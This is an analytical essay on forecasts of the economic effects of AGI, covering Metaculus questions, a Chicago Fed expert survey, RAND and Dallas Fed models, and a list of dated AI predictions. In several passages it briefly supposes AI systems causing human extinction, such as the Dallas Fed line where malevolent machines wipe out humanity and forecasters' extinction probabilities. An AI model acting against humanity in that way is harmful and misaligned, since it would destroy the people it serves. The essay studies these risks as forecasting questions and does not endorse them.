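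It isn't obvious whether to use the median or the mean, and the choice matters because a government would treat a 1% risk of extinction very differently from a 13% risk. The median describes a typical forecaster and is barely affected by a few people who enter 99% as a joke or a protest. The mean is the better estimate for someone who has no idea which forecasters are right. If each of the 70 is equally likely to have the correct view, the law of total probability gives the average of their forecasts, which is 13.2%. Forecasters' scores can't be used to settle the choice, because nobody would be alive to receive a score for a correct "yes".

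Metaculus also has a figure of 40% for the existential risk from an AGI that arrives before 2030. Existential risk is broader than extinction because it includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and it has no five-year limit. These differences must explain some of the gap between 1% and 40%, and who chose to answer must explain some of it too.

Unless they say otherwise, the other questions in the series assume that AGI has not caused extinction. A forecaster who gives extinction a 60% chance can therefore still accept the median growth forecast of 7.41%. That forecaster would see a 20% chance that the human economy is growing faster than 7.41% five years after AGI, which is half of the 40% chance that AGI does not cause extinction.

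Excluding worlds where people die out also changes the mix of worlds that remain. Suppose a fast intelligence explosion and a slow one are equally likely, and that people die out in 40% of the fast cases and 5% of the slow ones. Of every 200 possible worlds, 60 fast ones and 95 slow ones have survivors. The share of fast explosions drops from 50% to 39%, so the growth forecast should drop too, even though AI progress is no slower in any of the remaining worlds.

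The forecasts for poverty and growth are conditional on humanity not going extinct, so they also cover worlds in which a disaster leaves only ten million people alive.

### "If AGI comes" and "because AGI comes"

The forecasts reflect whatever tends to accompany AGI as well as what AGI causes, so the table does not show that AGI itself would cut American employment to 40%.

Metaculus' conditional pairs show the difficulty. In a conditional pair, forecasters estimate the probability of one event twice, once supposing that a second event happens and once supposing that it doesn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Forecasters saw a 56% chance that the value of Google's parent company would fall below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024,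 and a 44% chance if it didn't. The 12-point gap might measure the harm that Bing would do to Google, or it might come from something that would hurt Google and help Bing, such as a court ruling. The announcement notes that one factor may drive both events.

A common cause can produce a large gap even where there is no effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a worldwide boom in building chip factories and power stations. In a boom, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2031, and fast growth in the early 2030s has a 60% chance whether AGI comes or not. Without a boom, AGI has a 20% chance and fast growth 10%, again whether AGI comes or not. Then

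P(fast growth | AGI) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 50%

P(fast growth | no AGI) = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 20%.

In this example, fast growth is two and a half times as likely in worlds with AGI, even though AGI has no effect on growth. Funding AGI would therefore not raise growth.

The Five Years After AGI questions cover only the case where AGI arrives, so they don't show how the forecasts would differ without it. The nearest comparison is with unconditional questions. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 8% chance that the US employment ratio would fall below its pandemic low in 2030, while their median forecast for the ratio five years after AGI was 41.2%. The two are compatible, because most forecasters didn't expect general AI by 2030, let alone five years of it. The comparison suggests that they connect job losses with AGI, but the forecasts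 also cover different years. Metaculus also offers paired questions, where forecasters give a full distribution for the case where an event happens and another for the case where it doesn't. A labour ministry would learn more from a pair on US employment in 2036 if AGI arrives by 2031 and if it doesn't, though even that wouldn't show whether AGI caused the difference.

### Few people and few reasons

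Most of the quantities in the table have between 14 and 41 forecasters. The 28 people who answered about jobs aren't a random sample of good forecasters, but even if they were, the median for all good forecasters could easily lie anywhere between the ninth and the twentieth of their answers, ranked from lowest to highest. The median has also changed as people joined, from 47.6% with 16 forecasters in December 2024 to 37.5% with 23 in July 2025.

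Yes-or-no questions have moved further. The forecast chance of widely available life extension rose from 35% in January 2025, when 49 people had answered, to 65% by that November, when 88 had. The forecast chance of a universal basic income fell from 35% to 25% between March and July 2026, as the number of forecasters almost doubled. News may explain some of these changes, but new forecasters with different opinions would have the same effect. Nobody has tested any of the forecasts against an outcome.

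Aldred saw this weakness from the start. Aldred would defer to the community's forecast on short-range questions about geopolitics, but thought that for some long-range questions readers should find out how the forecasters reasoned before giving their numbers much weight. Aldred therefore asked for written comments, but by October 2026 the growth question had only three, the jobs question four, and the question on output per head none. Aldred had also hoped for an essay contest to produce concrete stories of how the future might go, but left Metaculus soon after the launch and thought the contest had become less likely. The series offers no prize money, so the most forecasters can get for careful work is a place on a leaderboard some time after 2035.

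### Whether the measures will still mean anything

Forecasts of growth after AGI are hard to interpret because output may no longer measure what people care about. Suppose doctors make a billion diagnoses a year at $100 each, and AI then provides ten billion for free. People get ten times as many diagnoses, but the contribution to measured output falls from $100 billion to zero. Statisticians also need to compare prices from one year to the next, which they can't do for a drug that didn't exist last year. With many free services and new products, measured growth of 7% could reflect a modest improvement or an enormous one.

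Counting people could become just as awkward. If a company runs a million copies of one digital employee for an afternoon and then deletes them, output per head depends on when the census takes place. The employment ratio is also hard to interpret, though less so. In a country where 40% of adults have jobs, the rest could be desperate or living contentedly on income from shares. The series also includes a question about happiness, Aldred's *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* (2024). In November 2025, the median among its 47 forecasters was 5.18, which is slightly below today's world average if the question uses the usual scale from 0 to 10.

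Long-range questions can also stop making sense. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that depends on the reports of a newspaper that later closes. Platforms either cancel such questions or let an arbiter decide. Metaculus says it will try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one. That should work if the US government reorganises its labour statistics, but would be harder if people no longer agreed on what counts as a job. Cancelling such questions would be fair to the forecasters, but it would remove the cases in which the world had changed the most.

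## What economists and forecasters said when given a scenario of rapid AI progress

While Metaculus relied on unpaid volunteers, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) paid people to answer similar questions about the American economy and explain their answers, which took about eight hours on average. Their study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, is a joint project of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030 and asked for forecasts under each, rather than asking about "AGI".

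### Who answered and what they had to imagine

The final sample, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the results combine the two AI groups as "AI experts". Only about 3% of the invited experts finished the survey. The invitation list included every living Nobel laureate in economics and many other famous names, but only two of the 69 economists came from that group.

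Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, for five to ten hours of work, while members of the public received $30 or $40 for finishing. The researchers also gave prizes of $100 to $500 for the best written reasons, rather than for accuracy. They checked whether each person's answers were consistent and wrote back to people whose answers weren't.

In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses the best human minds and workers. It finishes years of research in months or days, and no freelance programmer, call-centre worker, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it. A single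 AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts for both. Robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

An ability counts only if the AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than that professional's 2025 salary. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it, so respondents could assume that most businesses would adopt it slowly.

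Respondents first gave the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match. Then they forecast growth, jobs, wealth and other quantities for 2030 and 2050, both with everything considered and assuming each scenario.

### The answers

The table gives each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and its median forecasts.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
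|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rapid scenario | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Yearly US growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly US growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
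| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

(Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The richest tenth of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023.)

The unconditional forecast of 2.5% is slightly optimistic. Eight of nine forecasts by government agencies, banks and others for the same years lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. The rapid scenario adds about a percentage point, but growth stays below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. For comparison, the Metaculus median for world growth five years after AGI is 7.41%.

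In the rapid scenario, the economists expect workers' share of output to fall from 55% to 45% by 2050. Their growth figures imply an economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in their unconditional forecast, but they expect median household income to be only 7% higher, at $100,000 a year. So most of the extra output would go to owners of capital.

Karger and colleagues attribute about ten million lost jobs to AI in this scenario. They multiply the difference between participation in 2050 under rapid progress (55%) and slow progress (59.2%) by the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. They acknowledge that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress may differ in other ways, so the gap isn't purely an effect of AI. The 55% figure also depends on how responses are weighted. The economists who took part were younger and more European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the under-represented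 ones. Without that adjustment, the median is 58%.

### What the condition adds

The economists' answers fit together well. They gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, and their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. By the law of total probability, the overall forecast should be about

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%,

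which is what they said. (Medians don't have to combine this way, but here they do.)

Respondents answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and readers who disagree with the 14% can substitute their own figure. Someone who now gives the rapid scenario 50% but accepts the economists' other numbers gets a growth forecast of 2.8%, and someone who is certain of rapid progress gets 3.3%. If the economists are right about what follows, it hardly matters for growth whether the rapid scenario happens. There is some evidence that people think this way. In February 2026 a separate panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this sample did, yet its economic forecasts were much the same.

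The conditional questions also showed uncertainty that is missing from the unconditional median forecast, which describes an economy much like today's. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for growth in 2025–29, the middle 80% ran from 0.7% to 4.6% overall and from 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid progress. For 2050, the economists' forecasts under rapid progress implied roughly a one in seven chance of participation below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

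### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about the AI, meaning how capable it will become, and not about the economics. The survey lets the two be separated. Karger and colleagues split the total variation in the economists' forecasts into four parts. For growth in 2025–29, the shares are:

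- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario
- 16.1% from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario
- 4.9% from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- 0.3% from economists disagreeing about which scenario will happen

Most of the variation therefore reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for about fifty times as much of the variation as disagreement about the level AI will reach. For participation in 2050, the two shares are 39.7% and 0.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong.

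The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement adds little to the differences between their growth forecasts because they think growth depends so little on AI. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 25%. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.2 points if both think it would add one point to growth, but by 4 points if both think it would add 20, in which case Cunningham would be right about them. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the distributions, so anyone who expected 30% counted as expecting 10%. The result does show that arguing about AI timelines won't resolve much of the disagreement about growth among economists who expect AI to have modest effects.

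Respondents may also have interpreted the rapid scenario differently. If one imagined skilled robots and another imagined brilliant software but clumsy robots, the calculation would treat any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because the written reasons mostly departed from the scenario in the same direction, towards faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

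The public and the economists disagree much more about policy than about growth. Among the public, 57% support a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of the economists. The economists prefer retraining, which 72% support. They expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to leave growth unchanged and lower labor force participation by two percentage points by 2030. The two groups' growth forecasts are already close, so a better forecast probably wouldn't bring them together on policy.

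### How close the rapid scenario comes to a singularity

An AI that outperforms every freelance programmer and does years of research in days could presumably help design its successor, as Good's argument requires. The scenario doesn't specify whether it does. It describes the end of 2030, and respondents must judge for themselves what happens in the following years. The world described could be at the start of an intelligence explosion, or it could be one where the explosion has for some reason not happened.

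The dates of the growth questions make the answers harder to interpret. The "2030" question covers growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, ending almost a year before the date the scenario describes, so the 3.3% figure is for the years leading up to that world. The other question covers 2045 to 2049, after a boom could have ended. One economist pointed out that if AI spreads through the economy between 2040 and 2045, growth in the next five years could be lower than if it spreads later. An economy that quadrupled in the 2030s and then grew 3.5% a year would match the economists' median.

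They probably didn't have such a boom in mind, since they put the median household's income in 2050 only about a quarter above its 2023 level. If growth instead rises steadily from 3.3% to 3.5%, output in 2050 is about 40% higher than with slow AI progress. That gain is small given that, in the scenario, AI has by then been able to do most cognitive and physical work for twenty years. If AI takes over a fraction f of all working hours and the people it frees do more of the remaining work, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so a 40% gain requires AI to take over only 29% of working hours.

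The growth figures are consistent with the AI abilities in the scenario only if businesses adopt AI very slowly, and another answer suggests the economists expected this. They thought generative AI would assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050 under rapid progress. The superforecasters put the 2050 figure at 33%.

### Reasons for modest numbers

Economists most often gave slow adoption as their reason for expecting little growth from powerful technology. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which each took decades to raise productivity. One wrote that the typical manufacturer took fifty years to switch to electricity. Others expected shortages of power stations, chips and data centres, or thought that an ageing population, trade wars, lower immigration and climate change would offset part of the gain.

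Some tasks may also resist automation, and these would then limit total output. If building a house takes 100 hours of work and machines take over 80 of them, builders can put up five times as many houses, but no more until someone speeds up the other 20 hours. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. It limits how rich the economy can eventually become, but not how fast it gets there. A fivefold gain spread over twenty years is still 8.4% growth a year, so bottlenecks of this size can explain a forecast of 3.5% only if adoption is also slow.

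National accounts may also miss part of the gain at first. When a firm retrains its staff and reorganises its work around AI, statisticians record the cost but don't count the new way of working as an asset. Measured productivity is therefore too low in the early years and too high later, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. One economist suspected that AI would raise share prices more than output, and that if the gains went to a few rich people, there would be too little demand for what the machines could make.

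A few respondents lowered their growth forecasts to account for a possible catastrophe. They had to enter −100% if human economic activity ceased, and one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 40% once AGI exists. With 40% of the probability at −100%, growth would exceed the overall median in five out of six scenarios where humanity survives. The Metaculus growth question excludes extinction, so its median isn't strictly comparable with the survey's, though too few respondents adjusted for catastrophe to change the groups' medians much.

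### The reply from growth models

Economists who expect explosive growth usually start from what happens when AI replaces workers instead of helping them. At present, a firm that keeps buying machines gains less and less from each one, because it runs short of people to operate them. If it can buy AI workers too, that limit disappears. Twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice the output, which can pay for the next doubling. In the simplest version, growth is

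g = s·a − δ,

where s is the share of output that the economy invests, a is the yearly output from each dollar of machines and AI workers, and δ is the share of them that wears out each year. With s at 25% and δ at 10%, equipment that produces 50 cents a year per dollar gives growth of 2.5%. Equipment that produces $1.60 gives 30%.

So even full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, which would require AI workers and robots to earn back their cost in about seven months. But *a* rises whenever chips get cheaper or software improves. If AI also does the research, von Foerster's loop returns, and *a* rises faster as the economy grows.

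Published estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who see roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu counts the tasks that AI can do reliably and profitably in the near term, while Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that AI can do nearly all tasks.

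The rapid scenario is much nearer to the second case, which weakens the comparison with electricity. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, so the redesign had to wait for managers and engineers who understood the motors. In the rapid scenario, AI agents can run a publishing house or a film studio with the skill of a highly competent chief executive. New firms staffed by AI could compete with old firms that were slow to change. Delays caused by a shortage of skilled people should therefore shrink, while those caused by laws, construction times and customers' distrust would remain. The remaining delays could still hold growth well below 30%, but they seem less likely to hold it at 3.5% for twenty years.

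### RAND's two worlds

A simulation can show what happens if those delays are left out. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people, making each researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace any worker or researcher, and their number grows with spending on computer hardware. Output in Agent World is

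Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ω·N)]^0.65,

where K is ordinary capital, A the level of technology, H the number of human workers, N the number of AI agents and ω the number of human workers that each agent is worth. In Tool World, N is zero.

Nobody knows the true values of most of the model's AI parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 1,000 times. For example, an agent could be worth between one and ten workers, and society could spend between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computing hardware. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was 2.6 points, and Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs.

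By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average 3.55 times as large as the Tool World one, but a few runs with explosive growth account for much of that gap. At the median growth rates, 4.6% in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, it would be only about 1.7 times as large. The 4.6% is below the 5.3% that the AI experts forecast for the late 2040s, even though the model assumes perfect replacement of human labour, no political resistance and no accidents. These rates are averages over the period, though, so they hide an acceleration. By 2045 Agent World was growing more than 30 percentage points faster than Tool World in runs where agents made up at least 90% of researchers, but it gained little in runs where they made up less than a quarter.

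Sytsma says the direction of the result follows from the set-up, because the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The size of the gap depends on the ranges assumed for the model's inputs. The most influential input was the number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can support, which ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. As with the estimates of r for an intelligence explosion, much depends on how a modeller spreads probability over the range. The middle value is 0.005 if the spread is even and about 0.0003 if it is logarithmic. The 3.8-point gap is therefore an average over assumptions, and Sytsma doesn't claim it is a forecast.

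Sytsma also asked how much safety would have to be worth to justify staying in Tool World. Counting only the years to 2045, it would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's current yearly output, depending on how much one dislikes risk. That seems a low price for avoiding a serious chance of extinction. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.7 times.

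### The Dallas Fed's vertical line

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted American output per head from 1870 to 2024, with several possible paths to 2050, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. One path extends the historical trend of 1.9% growth a year, and another assumes AI raises productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points for ten years. Two more show a singularity. In the benign case, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, while in the other, malevolent machines wipe out humanity. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes the benign line as shooting straight up and the other as collapsing to zero.

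Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, correctly complained that neither line in the chart came from a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet. Wynne and Derr label both lines hypothetical, and they gave the extremes little weight because they saw little evidence for them. The chart can't show how fast the economy would grow after a singularity, since a vertical line has no growth rate. It also leaves out how long factories, laws and habits would take to change, which is where the economists and the growth models differ. The survey's respondents could assume that these changes take decades, while Sytsma's agents start work as soon as someone pays for the computers.

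Wynne and Derr's preferred line assumes 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, which they chose from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs that runs up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. Ten years at 0.3 points would make output per head in 2050 about 3% higher than the trend, while ten years at 1.5 points would make it about 16% higher. A 3% chance of output falling to zero would cancel the whole expected gain of 3%, so the extinction line matters even to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely.

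## A list of dated predictions from 2026 to 2060

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) lists 34 events and gives a probability for each, whereas the Dallas Fed's chart shows a singularity as a vertical line with no events along it. Ren and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote the list because the phrase "AI is going to change everything" is so vague. It can mean anything from automated customer service and a better ChatGPT to machines that soon surpass people at almost all intellectual work and then rebuild the physical world.

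Each item has a date and a single probability, and most have resolution criteria. Many come from Manifold, a site where users bet on each other's questions, with the dates changed. Some of the criteria are concrete. For example, the prediction of a two-way conversation with a dolphin or whale before 2040 counts as true if people can teach a dolphin a complicated trick by sound alone, in fewer than three rounds of feedback. Other items depend on somebody's opinion. In one, the mathematician Daniel Litt decides whether an AI's number theory paper is good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*.

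Only the predictions about people depend on humanity still existing. The one about energy use, for example, would come true even if people had died out and their machines were still running.

| Deadline | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | An AI scores over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 85% |
| November 2026 | AI meaningfully outperforms most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events | 60% |
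| 2027 | AI writes persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 85% |
| 2028 | AI outperforms most mathematicians in every area of research | 40% |
| 2033 | Robots build a house without human help | 75% |
| 2035 | Factories have made over a billion general-purpose robots | 60% |
| 2040 | World output doubles within four years | 75% |
| 2040 | Civilisation uses over 100 times as much energy as now | 40% |
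| 2040 | At least four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems are solved | 70% |
| 2040 | A therapy substantially slows or reverses ageing, if humanity survives | 75% |
| 2055 | Civilisation could have built a Dyson swarm by now if it had started in 2045 | 75% |
| 2060 | Historians agree that humanity faced a risk of catastrophe above 33% between 2025 and 2055 | 80% |

(A Dyson swarm is a huge number of satellites that orbit the Sun and collect its energy. The item requires 1% of the Sun's output.)

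The two researchers are about as confident on average in their predictions for the 2040s and 2050s as in those for the next few years, even though the later events are stranger. The 22 items listed under the near future average a 72% probability, and the 12 listed under the coming decades average 71%. This isn't a mistake, since later deadlines allow more time and the researchers chose which events to include.

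### What has come due

The SWE-bench prediction came true almost five months early. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, up from 80.8% for its predecessor, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). But by then the score had become poor evidence of the ability it was meant to measure. In February OpenAI had said that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The same Claude model scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

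The forecasting item is harder to grade. It was a bet against Kapoor and Narayanan, who had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, humans took the first two places and the best AI came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer cup. An AI won it on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of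 thousand dollars on it.

The human entrants in the cup aren't necessarily the world's best. Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which a team of ten leading bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. A score below zero means the professionals won. Metaculus reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the summer score was −0.26, a gap that chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

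A third comparison had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark by July. The firm Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast* (2026). It notes that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also asks whether the leading systems are partly copying market prices, since the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

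As written, the item probably came true, because AI only has to outperform *most* trained humans, and a system level with the professionals should beat the typical trained forecaster. If the comparison is with superforecasters, it did not come true, because nobody has shown that AI beats them. A "yes" doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan, whose prediction was specifically about teams, because the team of professionals hasn't lost. Ren and Khoja, however, treat a "yes" as equivalent to a refutation.

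If both items count as true, the Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.16, both better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. If the second item counts as false, its score is 0.36.

### Three Millennium Problems out of seven

The prediction about the Millennium Prize Problems isn't due until 2040, but progress on it has been fast. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems. Before 2026 only one had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003.

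Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the second solution in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's system proved that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which is a singularity in the same mathematical sense as von Foerster's. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the answer 88 hours after the project began. The proof covers a fluid under a smooth outside force. This is enough because Clay's formulation accepts a proof of any one of four statements, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that this proof establishes two of them, C and D.

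On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the 17-million-line formal proof the next day.

A fourth solution may be close. OpenAI has also produced a 1,147-page manuscript on the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous basis for the theory behind modern particle physics. A group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross is examining it, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). But Bellal's *Quand l’intelligence artificielle s'attaque aux sept énigmes mathématiques du millénaire* (2026) says the manuscript deals only with the theory's existence and doesn't prove the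 other half of the problem, the "mass gap".

That makes three of seven, with 14 years left to find one more. If each of the other four independently had only a 40% chance of being solved by 2040, the chance of at least one solution would be 1 − 0.6^4 = 87%. The original 70% now looks too low, even though it was far bolder than most AI researchers' forecasts.

The item doesn't define "solved". Clay requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of acceptance before it convenes a committee, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* (2026). Clay still counts only one problem as solved.

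The Riemann proof doesn't settle the list's other mathematical predictions. The prediction about outperforming most mathematicians requires publicly available AI that works in every area with almost no human input, whereas Alpöge used an internal model and directed it towards a promising approach. The *Annals* prediction also requires an AI to work without detailed guidance, on a budget of $100,000 a paper.

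### Checking the predictions against each other

A fourfold check of the later items turns up no outright contradiction, but it does bring out some beliefs that the list leaves unstated.

Doubling world output in four years takes average growth of 19% a year. Raising energy use a hundredfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2040 means doubling it every 2.3 years, which should almost never happen without a boom in output. Dividing the 40% chance of the energy rise by the 75% chance of an output boom then gives a 53% chance of the energy rise if output booms, so the two forecasts are consistent. Energy use is now about 20 terawatts, and a hundred times that, spread over the Earth's surface, would produce about 4 watts of heat per square metre, close to the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. To limit this heating, much of the energy would have to come from sunlight that would have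 warmed the ground anyway, or the machines would have to run in space.

The Dyson swarm item is more surprising. One per cent of the Sun's output is nearly 200 billion times what humanity uses today. Even if energy use had risen a hundredfold by 2045, reaching that level by 2055 would take 31 more doublings, or one every four months. Yet the list gives a 75% chance of being able to do this by 2055, and only a 40% chance of the hundredfold rise by 2040. It must therefore give at least 35% to futures in which energy use has not risen a hundredfold by 2040 but a swarm is within reach by 2055. Those futures require either a very sudden takeoff in manufacturing or a civilisation that builds far less than it could. The item would come true if someone showed that a swarm was feasible, even if nobody built one, so the 75% is easier to defend but much harder to check.

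The item about historians implies an estimate of the risk that, by 2055, a catastrophe kills more than 95% of the people alive in 2025. A forecaster who trusts later historians' judgment over her own should set her probability to the average of the estimates she expects from them. The list gives an 80% chance that historians will put the risk above 33%, which makes that average at least 26%. The list therefore implies a risk of at least 26%, unless the forecasters expect the historians to be wrong.

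The 80% seems too high for a different reason. Historians still disagree about how close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war, more than sixty years later. The item allows AI historians to replace human ones, and they might reach a consensus more easily.

Ren and Khoja give a 70% chance that deterministic weather models will work thirty days ahead by 2050, although chaos in the atmosphere makes forecasts useless after about 15 days. They explain in a footnote that they expect people to be able to control the weather by then. Without weather control, they say only that the chance is more than 1%. If it is 1%, the law of total probability requires the chance of weather control to be at least about 70%, which is a far bolder claim than the one in the list.

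### Do the near items support the remote ones?

Success on the near items is evidence for the remote ones only against people who disagreed about the near items. Imagine a sceptic who gave 50% to the SWE-bench item and 30% to the forecasting item. If both came true, the evidence favours Ren and Khoja's view over the sceptic's by a factor of

(0.85 × 0.60) / (0.50 × 0.30) = 3.4.

An economist could agree with every probability up to 2030 but expect factories, laws and habits to keep growth below 5% until 2060. The factor between her view and theirs would be exactly 1, and would stay at 1 however many programming benchmarks AI passes. Many of the economists in the Chicago Fed's survey held a similar view.

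By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on extinction risk had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, so their records gave no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk from AI.

The number of correct predictions will also be weaker evidence than it looks. Given their probabilities, about 24 of the 34 predictions should come true. If the predictions were independent, the total would very probably fall between 19 and 29, but they are strongly correlated. A war that destroyed the leading chip factories could make most of them fail, and one surprisingly good training method could make most of them succeed.

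AI forecasters can't yet fill the gap. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, while the robots and Dyson swarms are decades away. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, attributes AI's main advantage to speed, which lets it ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis, but there is no base rate for Dyson swarms.

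Questions about a world after AGI are also usually conditional. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the institute's plan to study this with Freeciv, a strategy game about the rise of civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what follows from a condition, instead of waiting for a single real case. The institute's experts also said that telling an AI to adopt the view that progress will be fast doesn't help much, because it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the view implies.

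The items in between will provide the most useful evidence, because they test whether ability in software carries over to factories and building sites. The list gives an 85% chance that by the end of 2030 AI will be able to do almost all of the computer-aided design work that people did in 2025. The robot-built house follows in 2033 and the billion robots in 2035. Making a billion robots in five years would mean building 200 million a year, more than twice the roughly 90 million vehicles that carmakers build annually. If nobody has managed the house by 2033, the 75% probability of a doubling of output should fall sharply, even if every prediction about software has come true.

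### A contest that asked for stories

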